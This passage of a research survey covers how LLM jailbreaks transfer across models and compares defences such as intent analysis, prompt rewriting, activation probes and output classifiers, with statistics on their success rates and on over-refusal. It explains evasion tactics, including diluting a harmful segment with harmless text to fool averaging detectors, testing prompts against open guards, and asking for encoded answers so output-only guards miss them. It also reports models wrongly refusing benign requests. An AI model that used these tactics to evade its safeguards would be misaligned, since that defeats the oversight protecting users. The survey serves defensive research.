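| Rewriting plus a diverting task | 66.6% | 32.3% |
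| Requests presented as code | 54.6% | 18.0% |
| Mutated templates | 52.2% | 7.8% |
| Revision after each reply | 50.2% | 28.4% |
| Persuasion | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Scrambled text | 41.5% | 22.9% |

Success rates fell by about half or more when prompts were reused on another model, but much of that drop must come from something other than the reuse, most likely the different target models. The code and scrambled-text attacks use fixed templates, which produce the same prompt whatever the source model, and their rates also fell sharply. Persuasion kept more of its success than either fixed attack, so its prompts don't seem to depend much on the model they were made for.

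Some prompts succeeded more often on the target model than on the source model. For attacks that revise the prompt after each reply, the success rate on the target averaged 1.34 times the rate on the source. *SoK* suggests that prompts written against a well-defended model can fail on that model but succeed on a weaker one. This is plausible, but the ratio is unstable when the source rate is small. One attack had an average ratio of 2.62, although its reused prompts succeeded only 11% of the time.

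### Strong prompts and similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict which prompts will transfer. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and each model answered each prompt ten times. The StrongREJECT judge scored each of the roughly two million responses from 0 to 1.

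They summarised the ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ for each prompt and model in two ways:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j \qquad\qquad \text{success} = \max_j\, s_j$$

A prompt that gets nine refusals and one answer scoring 0.9 has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Such gaps were common, and for nearly one prompt in five the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. Strength is a better guide than success to what a single query would achieve, because success takes the best of ten attempts.

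To measure how similar two models are, the researchers compared which prompts each model treats as alike. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 others with the closest activations, its nearest neighbours. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is

$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

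where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of links from each prompt to its neighbours. The score is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has.

Suppose each model links each of four prompts to one neighbour. The prompts ask for a bread recipe, a cake recipe, a birthday poem and a love poem. Model A links the two recipes to each other and the two poems to each other. Model B does the same, except that it links the cake recipe to the birthday poem. The models share three of five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Because the prompts are harmless, the score doesn't simply measure whether the models refuse the same things.

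For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted whether its success on the other (the target) would reach 0.5, which counted as succeeding. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

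Strong prompts transferred most predictably between similar models, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Transfer between less similar models varied and was sometimes strong. Among models with at least 14 billion weights, predictability rose more steadily with similarity. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, so some of the pattern may reflect how closely related those three are.

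The measure also doesn't capture how often prompts transfer. A target that refuses 99% of jailbreaks could still score near 1 if the few that succeed were among the strongest on the source.

The researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. This made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better between them, which is evidence that similarity helps cause transfer.

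Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, a deeper problem than safety training failing to cover unusual inputs. The two explanations are hard to separate, because models that represent text similarly may also extend their safety training to new inputs in the same way, leaving the same gaps.

### Two training runs on the same data

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models trained in the same way on the same data have different weaknesses, whereas they should have nearly the same ones if similarity matters. For each of 25 collections of pre-training data, the researchers took three models from separate pre-training runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, changing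 only the order of the training examples, to get 150 models.

The researchers ran each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model. For each pair of models, they compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal. The second column below shows the correlation between these rates, corrected for sampling noise. The third column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, and shows their success rate on the other model divided by their success rate on the first.

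| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Success kept by the strongest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| The same data, in different runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

Strong prompts carried over well even between models trained on different data, which agrees with Angell and colleagues, but the ranking of attacks was less consistent. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of model pairs from the same pre-training run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, their order reversed on a model from a different run a quarter of the time. A ranking based on one model therefore depends partly on chance in that model's training.

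This means a model pre-trained again from scratch needs its own safety tests, even if the data hasn't changed. If a developer repeats only the last stages of training, the model will probably keep its old weaknesses. The experiment didn't test whether better safety training would remove them, because the repeats used the same examples in a different order.

The largest of these models had one billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. The judge also counted non-refusals rather than useful answers, and it missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while a check against human labels suggested 28%. The main result doesn't depend on this judge, though. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses themselves, models from the same run still agreed more closely than models from different runs.

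### The same methods on six models

The prompts in these experiments were fixed in advance. An attacker who can query the target may do better by trying several variants or generating new prompts. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks on six models, and the table shows the method from each family with the best average across the models. They used 100 harmful requests, so each figure is both a count and a percentage. The second column shows the number of queries allowed per request.

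| Attack family | Queries | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 5 | 58 | 4 | 16 | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| Persona | 5 | 99 | 9 | 59 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules about output style | 5 | 94 | 19 | 46 | 92 | 38 | 8 |
| Prompts made on other models | 15 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |
| Disguise | 36 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 60 |
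| Prompts written by a helper model | 80 | 91 | 81 | 91 | 95 | 87 | 12 |
| Plain requests | 80 | 98 | 9 | 27 | 67 | 11 | 9 |

As the persona prompts show, a method that works on nearly every request to one model can be worse than nothing on another.

The best disguise method transferred much better, with success rates of 97% to 100% on five models and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. But it had 36 queries, enough to try each of its three templates 12 times. When it tried each template only once, its average success rate was 82% on GPT-4o and 16% on Claude Sonnet 4. The other three disguise methods did worse on Claude Sonnet 4, where two scored zero and one scored 24%. One of the two that scored zero had scored 80% on GPT-4o.

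Most of the disguise templates have fixed wording, so these results, like Cui and colleagues' claim that attacks carry over, come from sending much the same prompts to every model. Prompts developed on other models are a stricter test of transfer. One set, which a search had optimised on Vicuna and Llama 2, succeeded on 93% of requests to Vicuna, 97% to Llama 2 and 94% to GPT-3.5, with 15 queries per request. It succeeded on 30% of requests to Llama 3.1, 13% to GPT-4o and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 22%, 7% and 5% for plain requests. Optimising on the older models therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage on the newer ones.

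The prompt in the table worked better on Claude Sonnet 4, with a 44% success rate, but it succeeded only 2% of the time on the much older Llama 2, where plain requests succeeded 7% of the time. A model's age is evidently a poor predictor of which attacks will work on it.

Luo and Han later ran five of the attacks on two small models from 2026, using 200 different requests. The disguise method that had led on the older models succeeded on 99.5% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but only 7.5% to GPT-5.4-mini. The prompt made on other models succeeded on 96% and 74%, respectively. An attacker who tried only the disguise method on GPT-5.4-mini would therefore have thought the model quite safe. Both models had reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to jailbreak.

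*SoK* found similar differences among larger models. Its most successful attack overall scored 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and zero on Qwen2.5-Max. The 13 attacks averaged 17% on o1-mini, 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on Qwen3-235B, the same as on the older and far smaller Mistral 7B. The paper credits the improvement in some recent models to reasoning about safety, extensive testing and layered protection, but didn't test these explanations. The Qwen3 result shows that newer models aren't always more resistant.

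### Trying a prompt on a small model first

Defenders can use transfer too. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending each prompt to a very small model before it reaches the main one. If the small model produces harmful text, the prompt is probably a jailbreak.

The idea depends on jailbreaks carrying over from large models to small ones. To check this, the researchers generated prompts against three large models and tried them on six small ones with 125 million to one billion weights. They counted a prompt as transferring if it succeeded on both models. Prompts from a search that used the large model's weights transferred at rates up to 88%. Prompts from a method that evolves readable text reached 53% at best, and for most pairs of models the rate was below 20%.

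A jailbreak that works on the small model only some of the time can still be detected, because harmless prompts almost never lead that model to write anything harmful. The safeguard therefore has the small model draft 20 replies and passes each one, with the prompt, to an ordinary guard model. It blocks the prompt if the guard flags more than 15% of the drafts, or at least four. A jailbreak that gets a harmful draft 30% of the time produces six on average, enough to block it even though most of the drafts look safe. A refusal from the small model also counts as a warning. The user never sees the drafts, so their quality doesn't matter.

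Cai and colleagues compared this with two ordinary uses of Llama Guard 2, checking the prompt alone and checking the prompt with the large model's full answer. With the better of two draft models, the safeguard missed an average of 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than checking the prompt alone, and 17.4% fewer than checking both.

It also rejected jailbreaks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while checking the full answer took more than five minutes with one of the large models, mainly because that model had to write the answer first. For harmless prompts, the drafts added only 0.6% to the total time.

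The results varied widely around the averages. Compared with checking the prompt alone, the reduction was 57% for the attack that uses the model's weights but only 7.7% for the one that evolves readable text. Compared with checking the answer, the reduction averaged 17 percentage points with a standard deviation of 45, so the safeguard must have done worse than checking the answer in some settings.

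The weak result on readable text matters most for single-query jailbreaks, which usually rely on readable disguises. A model with 125 million weights may be too limited to interpret a subtle request and answer it. In the surprise-party example, its reply to a question about a narrow hallway might be a few muddled sentences about furniture, which the guard would not flag. The draft model has to be capable enough for the disguise to work on it as it does on the large model, but a more capable draft model takes longer to run.

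The safeguard accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 on its own. But the prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how the safeguard handles harmless questions that sound dangerous. A small model with weak safety training might answer such questions carelessly and cause over-refusal.

Cai and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about the draft model. They argue that such attackers would struggle because the small and large models divide text into different tokens, which makes it hard to optimise a prompt against both at once. This argument applies to searches that use the models' weights, but not to a disguise that only the large model can understand.

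### What carries over to frontier systems

Most evidence for transfer comes from open models without a guard in front of them. A frontier model usually has safeguards that its provider designed separately, so a transferred prompt that works on the model itself can still fail on the deployed product.

Suppose two companies have models so alike that 80% of the jailbreaks that work on the first also work on the second. If the second company adds a guard that stops 90% of those, an outsider would see 8% of the jailbreaks succeed on its model and might conclude that the models have little in common.

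*JailBound* (2026) tested prompts made on Qwen2.5-14B against many other models. The prompts transferred least to systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, more to Google's Gemini models, and most to the most vulnerable open models. The difference could come from the safeguards around the models or from the models themselves, and the paper says its experiments can't separate the two. Transfer was only somewhat higher within the Qwen2.5 family, with average rates of 36% to 50% on three smaller Qwen2.5 models, compared with 24% to 50% on four Llama models.

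Resistance in the model itself carries over to any product that uses the model, but a model protected only by the guard would be exposed in any product without that guard.

For frontier systems, there is better evidence that attack methods carry over from other models than that a single finished prompt does. Luo and Han left the most advanced commercial systems out of their main tests because attacks had almost no success on them in pilot runs. But these systems may still be vulnerable to existing methods. In He and colleagues' tests of newer closed models, two older attacks that generate new prompts for the target rarely succeeded with one call, but succeeded on about a third of requests with 20 calls.

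Results on commercial systems are also hard to reproduce. Luo and Han point out that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account it has flagged for repeated violations, so the same prompt could succeed for one user and fail for another. A researcher who sends thousands of jailbreaks from one account may be testing stricter filters than a new customer would face.

Angell and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model, partly because developers can examine and update them separately. Such safeguards also make an attacker's private preparation less useful. An attacker can use an open model to test whether a disguise is likely to fool a similar model, but not whether it will get past a guard that only the provider has. The attacker has to test that on the real system, where failed attempts can trigger a flag. A provider that relies on a guard anyone can download loses much of this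 advantage, because attackers can test their prompts against it privately.

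## Defences that work out what a request is for

Even a guard model that only its provider can run still has to interpret each prompt, which is hard when the prompt's intent is well disguised. Some defences therefore work out what a request is for before any model answers it. The target model can do this itself, or separate models can do it first.

### Asking the model to state the purpose

In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that needs no training and calls the target model twice. In the first call, the model describes the essential intention behind the prompt, with attention to safety, ethics and law, but doesn't answer it. In the second, it receives the prompt again, along with its description and an instruction to follow its safety rules, and then answers. If a user asks which characters could return in a sequel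 to the detective novel, the model should first note that the user wants to know who survives.

The researchers tested Intention Analysis on eight models with up to five kinds of attack. The attacks' average success rate fell from 79.0% to 2.9% on Vicuna-7B and from 4.0% to 0.2% on GPT-3.5. For all but one kind of attack, they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the true size of the drop is uncertain. The extra call raised the average time per prompt from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds on Vicuna-7B and from 6.1 to 8.3 seconds on GPT-3.5. In a test of general helpfulness, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 67B each lost eight or nine percentage points, while the other models changed by less than four.

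Most of the models identified hidden purposes more reliably than they refused them. In one set of attacks, most named more than 90% of the purposes but, without the defence, answered only about 30% of the prompts safely. Naming the purpose didn't guarantee a safe answer. Among models that recognised nearly all the purposes, the share of harmful final answers ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B-Chat. This fits the evidence from models' internal signals that recognition and refusal are separate steps.

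It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the stated purpose. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every description with a blank or with random words, persona attacks still succeeded less than 10% of the time, far below the undefended rate. They attribute this to the format of the exchange, but the repeated safety instructions may also have helped.

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Two attacks that wrap a request in a long template succeeded 9% to 13% of the time. Instructions in some of these templates overrode the request for an analysis, which is possible because the same model reads both. *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts designed to mislead intent checks usually got past them on GPT-4o.

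### Training the model to find the purpose

Models differ in how well they infer intent when asked, so *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) trains them to do it. The method, Intent-FT, starts with 100 disguised harmful prompts, each paired with the plain request behind it. A teacher model receives both versions and writes a short explanation that leads from the disguised prompt to the plain request, followed by a safe reply. The model being trained receives only the disguised prompt and has to produce the explanation and the reply.

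The researchers added five harmless prompts for every harmful one so that the model would stay useful on ordinary requests. For GPT-4.1 mini, they used ten to avoid triggering OpenAI's checks on training data. The harmless prompts also came with a stated purpose. The explanations never label a prompt as safe or harmful, because a single wrong label could lead the model to refuse a harmless request.

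The training objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \left[\log p_\theta(\rho_i \mid q_i) + \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q_i, \rho_i)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $q_i$ is a prompt, $\rho_i$ is the stated purpose and $y_i$ is the reply. The left-hand term is small when the model recovers the purpose from the prompt, and the right-hand term is small when it gives the right reply for that purpose. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a longer answer. In use, the system adds a tag to the end of every prompt, after which the model always starts by stating a purpose.

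The tag helps with shallow alignment because the opening words of the reply no longer determine whether the model refuses. When the researchers began the reply with agreeable words, the attack success rate before Intent-FT was 41% on Llama-3.1-8B and 56% on Qwen2.5-7B. After Intent-FT, it was 3% on both.

The next table shows success rates for three other attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for harm, and only those with the highest score counted as successes.

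| Attack | Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | None | 49% | 63% | 86% |
| Fictional framing | Intention Analysis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fictional framing | Intent-FT | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Revision after each reply | None | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Revision after each reply | Intention Analysis | 32% | 89% | 60% |
| Revision after each reply | Intent-FT | 19% | 22% | 40% |
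| Search over added text | None | 90% | 99% | 63% |
| Search over added text | Intention Analysis | 17% | 92% | 48% |
| Search over added text | Intent-FT | 7% | 49% | 0% |

Intention Analysis completely stopped the fictional-framing attack on all three models, and on Qwen it did slightly better than Intent-FT. This attack uses one fixed template, so it is a fair example of a single-query disguise. The revision attack could send up to 45 prompts per request, in three rounds of 15, and succeeded if any one of them worked. On Qwen, Intention Analysis lowered the revision attack's success rate only from 99% to 89%, while Intent-FT lowered it to 22%.

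If every attempt had the same chance of success, 89% over 45 attempts would mean about 5% per attempt, and 22% would mean about 0.6%. Even Intention Analysis therefore probably stopped most individual prompts. For the same attack and defence on Llama-3.1-8B, Chen, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 5% instead of 32%, probably because they used prepared prompts rather than a new search against the defended model.

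Two details of the comparison favour Intent-FT. The tests on GPT-4.1 mini used a simplified version of Intention Analysis that makes only one call. The researchers also changed the attack that searches over added text. It normally uses the probability that the model will begin with a particular word to guide its search. This doesn't work when every reply begins with a stated purpose, so they used refusal phrases as the guide instead. These are probably a cruder guide, so some of the apparent protection may come from a weaker attack.

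The evidence that the stated purposes themselves matter is stronger for Intent-FT than for Intention Analysis. Yeo and colleagues took prompts that had jailbroken the original models and added the purposes that Intent-FT models had written for those prompts. Most then failed on the original Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, though the effect on Qwen was limited. In a separate test on Llama, 60 disguised training examples were enough for a strong defence.

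Intent-FT also reduced over-refusal on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, while Intention Analysis increased it. For example, when a student asked how to "smash" an exam, the Intent-FT model treated the question as a request for help doing well, while models with other defences refused or treated it as a request for help cheating. Intent-FT changed accuracy on three reasoning tests by between −4.8 and +1.9 percentage points.

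### Rewriting the prompt before the model sees it

A company that uses someone else's model may not be able to retrain it, but it can use other models to check prompts before they reach it. In *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026), one model rewrites the prompt in five versions, each more direct than the original, that keep the user's aim but drop unnecessary context. Four smaller models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each version.

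SRD-GUARD blocks the prompt if any version scores 6 or more, and passes it on unchanged if all six score below 3. For anything in between, it calculates

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} S_i - S_0$$

where $S_0$ is the original's score and $S_1$ to $S_5$ are the scores of the rewrites. If $\Delta$ is positive, the prompt looked safer with its original context, which may have been a disguise. The system then sends the highest-scoring rewrite to the target model with a warning. Otherwise it sends the original with a warning.

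An organiser might ask the office assistant, which may not help with surprise parties, how to get thirty people quietly into Sam's flat before six, supposedly for a fire drill. The original request scores 3.5. The five rewrites leave out the drill and score 5.0, 4.5, 5.5, 4.0 and 5.0, for an average of 4.8. Since the difference $\Delta$ is 1.3, the assistant receives the riskiest version, which scored 5.5. The defence sends this version because a model is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request when the wording is plain.

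The rewriting model must not add aims that aren't in the prompt. If the organiser asks only how to move thirty people through a narrow hallway, the text contains no hidden purpose for a rewrite to expose.

Wang and colleagues disguised 300 AdvBench requests in three ways and tried them on a version of Llama 3 8B without the usual safeguards and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has them. They measured over-refusal on 300 harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous. The table gives averages over the three attacks.

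| Defence | Llama: attacks stopped | Llama: harmless requests refused | DeepSeek: attacks stopped | DeepSeek: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD-GUARD | 91.4% | 8.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| SRD-GUARD without rewriting | 50.7% | 8.5% | 64.5% | 16.5% |
| SRD-GUARD with one scoring model | 90.3% | 37.0% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 84.6% | 45.7% | 98.7% | 38.3% |

Without an added defence, the models refused 5.7% and 10.0% of the harmless requests, so SRD-GUARD raised the refusal rate by only about two percentage points. Rewriting accounts for much of SRD-GUARD's success against attacks, and using several scoring models keeps false refusals low.

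However, a provider that chose different scoring models might get much worse results than those in the table. When the researchers added a fifth small model, the share of attacks stopped in one test fell from 85% to 66%, and false refusals rose from 8% to 32%.

The defence also adds delay. It scores six versions of each prompt with four models, and the target model can't start until all 24 scores are ready because they may change the prompt it receives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SRD-GUARD may need substantially more hardware than a single classifier.

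### Checking structure as well as meaning

*DoubtProbe* is a less direct defence that doesn't need to identify the hidden purpose. It turns the prompt into a structured outline, rebuilds the prompt from that outline alone, and compares the rebuilt prompt with the original. It blocks the prompt if important content has gone missing.

This works because the request is rebuilt from the outline alone. If two different prompts produce the same outline, no procedure can reliably restore both from it. Suppose the request for a table of forty characters becomes an outline that mentions their ages and jobs but not their last appearances. The rebuilt request will lack that column, and comparing it with the original will reveal the gap. The comparison can therefore expose a disguise that causes errors in the outline.

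A separate check reads the original prompt for harmful meaning, and either check can block it. The paper tested the two checks together on Qwen2.5-72B with 3,672 harmful prompts, all prepared in advance. The average success rate across the test sets fell from 23.7% to 3.3%. The table shows what each check contributed on three of the sets, and its last column gives the average share of harmless prompts refused.

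| Checks used | Persona prompts | Prompts from an iterative attack | Code prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Structure | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Meaning | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

DoubtProbe's structure check nearly eliminated successful code attacks but barely affected persona prompts. A persona prompt is usually a coherent piece of writing, so an outline can preserve it well. The meaning check therefore had to catch these prompts, and it missed many of them.

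Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can test prompts against the defence. Three attacks that ran against the defended system had success rates of 4%, 10% and 22%. The 10% rate was for the iterative attack whose prepared prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time.

The harmless prompts were easier than those used to test SRD-GUARD, so the false-alarm rate of about 2% is not directly comparable with SRD-GUARD's 8% to 12%. The undefended model refused none of the harmless prompts, even those that sounded alarming. With Llama-3.1-70B instead of Qwen, the false-alarm rate was 4.6%.

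DoubtProbe added 5% to the response time in a small test of ten prompts, each measured three times. The delay is small because the target model writes its answer while the checks run, and the system holds the answer back until they finish. The provider still has to run the additional model calls.

### Finding one harmful part in a long prompt

A defence that gives a whole prompt one score can miss a harmful part surrounded by harmless text. Suppose a detector divides a prompt into five segments and gives them risk scores of 0.9, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The average is

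$$\frac{0.9 + 4 \times 0.02}{5} = 0.196$$

while the maximum is 0.9. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the average misses the harmful segment and the maximum catches it. With 19 harmless segments instead of four, the average falls to 0.064 but the maximum stays the same. An attacker can therefore defeat averaging simply by adding text, as a diverting task often does.

Using the maximum creates a different problem, because every extra segment is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 segments is

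$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18%. To bring this back to 1% for the whole prompt, the rate per segment would have to be about 0.05%, and a threshold that strict would miss more real harm.

One compromise is to block a prompt only if at least two segments are flagged. With the same 1% error rate, a prompt with 20 harmless segments would be blocked only 1.7% of the time. But a prompt with a single harmful segment, like the one in the example, would get through. The 1.7% figure also assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true of real text, since a chemist's question may use alarming words throughout.

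*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the model's activations. Its detector is a probe, a small calculation that scores each token for harm, much like measuring activations along a harm direction. The probe averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens to get a window score. Earlier probes of this kind gave most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so a few technical terms could trigger an alarm in a harmless conversation.

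In training, the new probe scores an exchange by averaging its highest windows:

$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in T_K} \bar{z}_t$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the score of the window ending at token $t$, and $T_K$ contains the $K$ highest-scoring windows. The researchers use $K = 8$. Harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower this average, but one high window is no longer enough to raise it. The windows overlap, so eight in a row cover only 23 tokens and a short harmful passage can still count fully. Training also penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges, to discourage isolated spikes. When the probe is in use, a running average gives each new window a weight of 10%, so a brief spike has little effect unless the following text supports it.

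The researchers compared probes with the threshold set so that 1% of whole harmless exchanges caused a false alarm, which keeps false alarms from multiplying across segments. On exchanges about biological weapons, the new method raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. It adds almost no delay because it reuses activations the model already computes, but running it therefore requires access to the model's internals.

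Performance depended heavily on the harmless examples. On a scale from 0 to 100 that emphasises low false-alarm rates, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 96 when the harmless examples came from general chats, but 68 when both the harmful and harmless conversations were about biology. Telling biology from other subjects is evidently much easier than telling harmful from legitimate purposes within biology. The researchers report that long expert conversations still cause false alarms. They didn't test the probe against attackers who know about it, and suggest that such attackers could weaken the signal by mixing in harmless text.

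Another defence is to remove harmless text before scoring, so that it doesn't hide a harmful part. Chen, Wang and colleagues propose SENTINEL, which compares short stretches of the prompt with short stretches of the answer as the model writes it. The answer usually reflects the real request even when the prompt disguises it, so the parts that match best tend to reveal that request. SENTINEL keeps those parts and measures how strongly they activate the model's refusal direction. It repeats this every ten tokens, up to ten times, and stops the answer if the activation is too high.

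On Vicuna-7B, SENTINEL cut the success rate of an attack that mixes harmful and harmless requests from 58% to 1%, and that of an iterative attack from 67% to 7%. But it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 5% to 21% on Vicuna-7B and from 7% to 30% on Llama 3 8B. It wrongly refused only 2% to 3% of ordinary requests. Each check can take up to 1.5 seconds, and a long harmless answer may go through all ten checks.

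The researchers also tried to defeat SENTINEL using full access to Vicuna-7B's weights. Of the prompts that hid the request from the matching step, 3% to 7% succeeded. These prompts often produced off-topic or meaningless answers, which is another example of the attacker's dilemma.

### When the purpose isn't in the text

All these defences depend on some trace of the purpose in the prompt or the answer. When the locksmith's apprentice and the burglar send exactly the same question, there is no such trace. For a prompt $x$, any defence that sees only the text must satisfy

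$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x, \text{malicious}) = P(\text{refuse} \mid x, \text{honest})$$

If 1,000 people send the same question and 20 of them are burglars, refusing stops those 20 but also turns away 980 honest users, while answering helps all 1,000, including the burglars. A more capable detector can't tell the two groups apart, because it receives identical evidence from both. Test sets tend to hide this problem by labelling each prompt as harmful or harmless, as if everyone who sent it had the same purpose.

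Context in the prompt helps only if it is true. Wang and colleagues point out that a stated research purpose may be a genuine part of a request or a cover for a harmful one. A defence that strips it out will make some honest requests look more harmful, and one that treats it as true will accept false claims of permission like those in the Cisco Talos logs. They conclude that SRD-GUARD can't stop every attack without some false refusals.

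An attacker can exploit a defence that infers intent by copying a question that honest users often ask. The provider then has to either decide how much help is acceptable no matter who is asking, or look for evidence outside the text, such as a verified profession or the account's history.

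## Checking answers and combining safeguards

When a provider can't tell from a prompt what the sender intends, it can still decide what the answer may contain. A burglar and a locksmith's apprentice who ask how to pick a lock in the same words would get the same answer, so the provider only has to judge whether that answer would do too much harm if misused.

Checking the answer also makes disguise harder. An attacker can make a request look like almost anything, but the answer is useful to them only if it contains the forbidden content. A good answer to the question about a sequel names the detective novel's survivors, and a guard model can recognise those names without working out the user's intent.

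An attacker can get round this by having the model disguise the answer too. Suppose the user asks the model to call every character by the name of a flower, and it answers that the rose poisoned the tulip. A guard that checks only the answer has nothing to flag, but the user knows which flower is which and learns that the sister did it. A guard that checks the prompt and the answer together can also decode the names.

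Checking answers also fails when the harm is spread across several answers. A user could ask about the novel a chapter at a time, and no single reply would give the ending away. A guard that waits for the full answer also delays the reply, while one that checks the answer as the model writes it may let the user see part of a harmful answer before stopping it.

### Training a model on the safety of its answers

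OpenAI built this kind of judgement into GPT-5 itself, with a method it calls safe-completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the problem with an example from o3, an earlier model trained to either answer or refuse. When asked for the same technical details about setting off a firework material in two wordings, o3 refused the slightly more suspicious-sounding one and fully answered the other.

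Safe-completion training starts with examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply by

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the reply is and $s$ is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a reader asks how the clues in the novel fit together. An explanation that names the murderer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, which earns 0.1. A reply that explains how detective novels plant clues, and suggests chapters to reread, might score 0.6 and 1. It earns the most, so training pushes the model towards replies like it.

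Intent still matters in one case, when the user openly says they want to hurt someone. The model should then refuse even information it would give anyone else. An attacker who hides that intent gains only the general answer that any other user would get.

To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and about equally safe answers to clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over one point on a scale from 1 to 4, because it offered safe alternatives where the other version refused. GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points for ambiguous requests and 10 for malicious ones, but those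 two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two smaller models on requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

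These prompts came from ordinary use, so the results provide little evidence of whether the training works against someone deliberately trying to get round it. The method also relies on the judgement of the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A separate guard avoids that problem, but it needs examples of what to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated these examples from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what is and isn't allowed. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining school chemistry but forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals.

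A model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each category. To produce more examples, the researchers translated these, rephrased them and wrapped them in known kinds of jailbreak. They also used a model to generate new attacks, and added harmless material from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new training data.

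The system has two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and its training covers prompts that try to set up a code, like the one with the flowers. The other reads only the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as

$$p_t > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. This lets users read answers as the model writes them. It also means that a single high estimate ends the answer, even if the rest would have been harmless.

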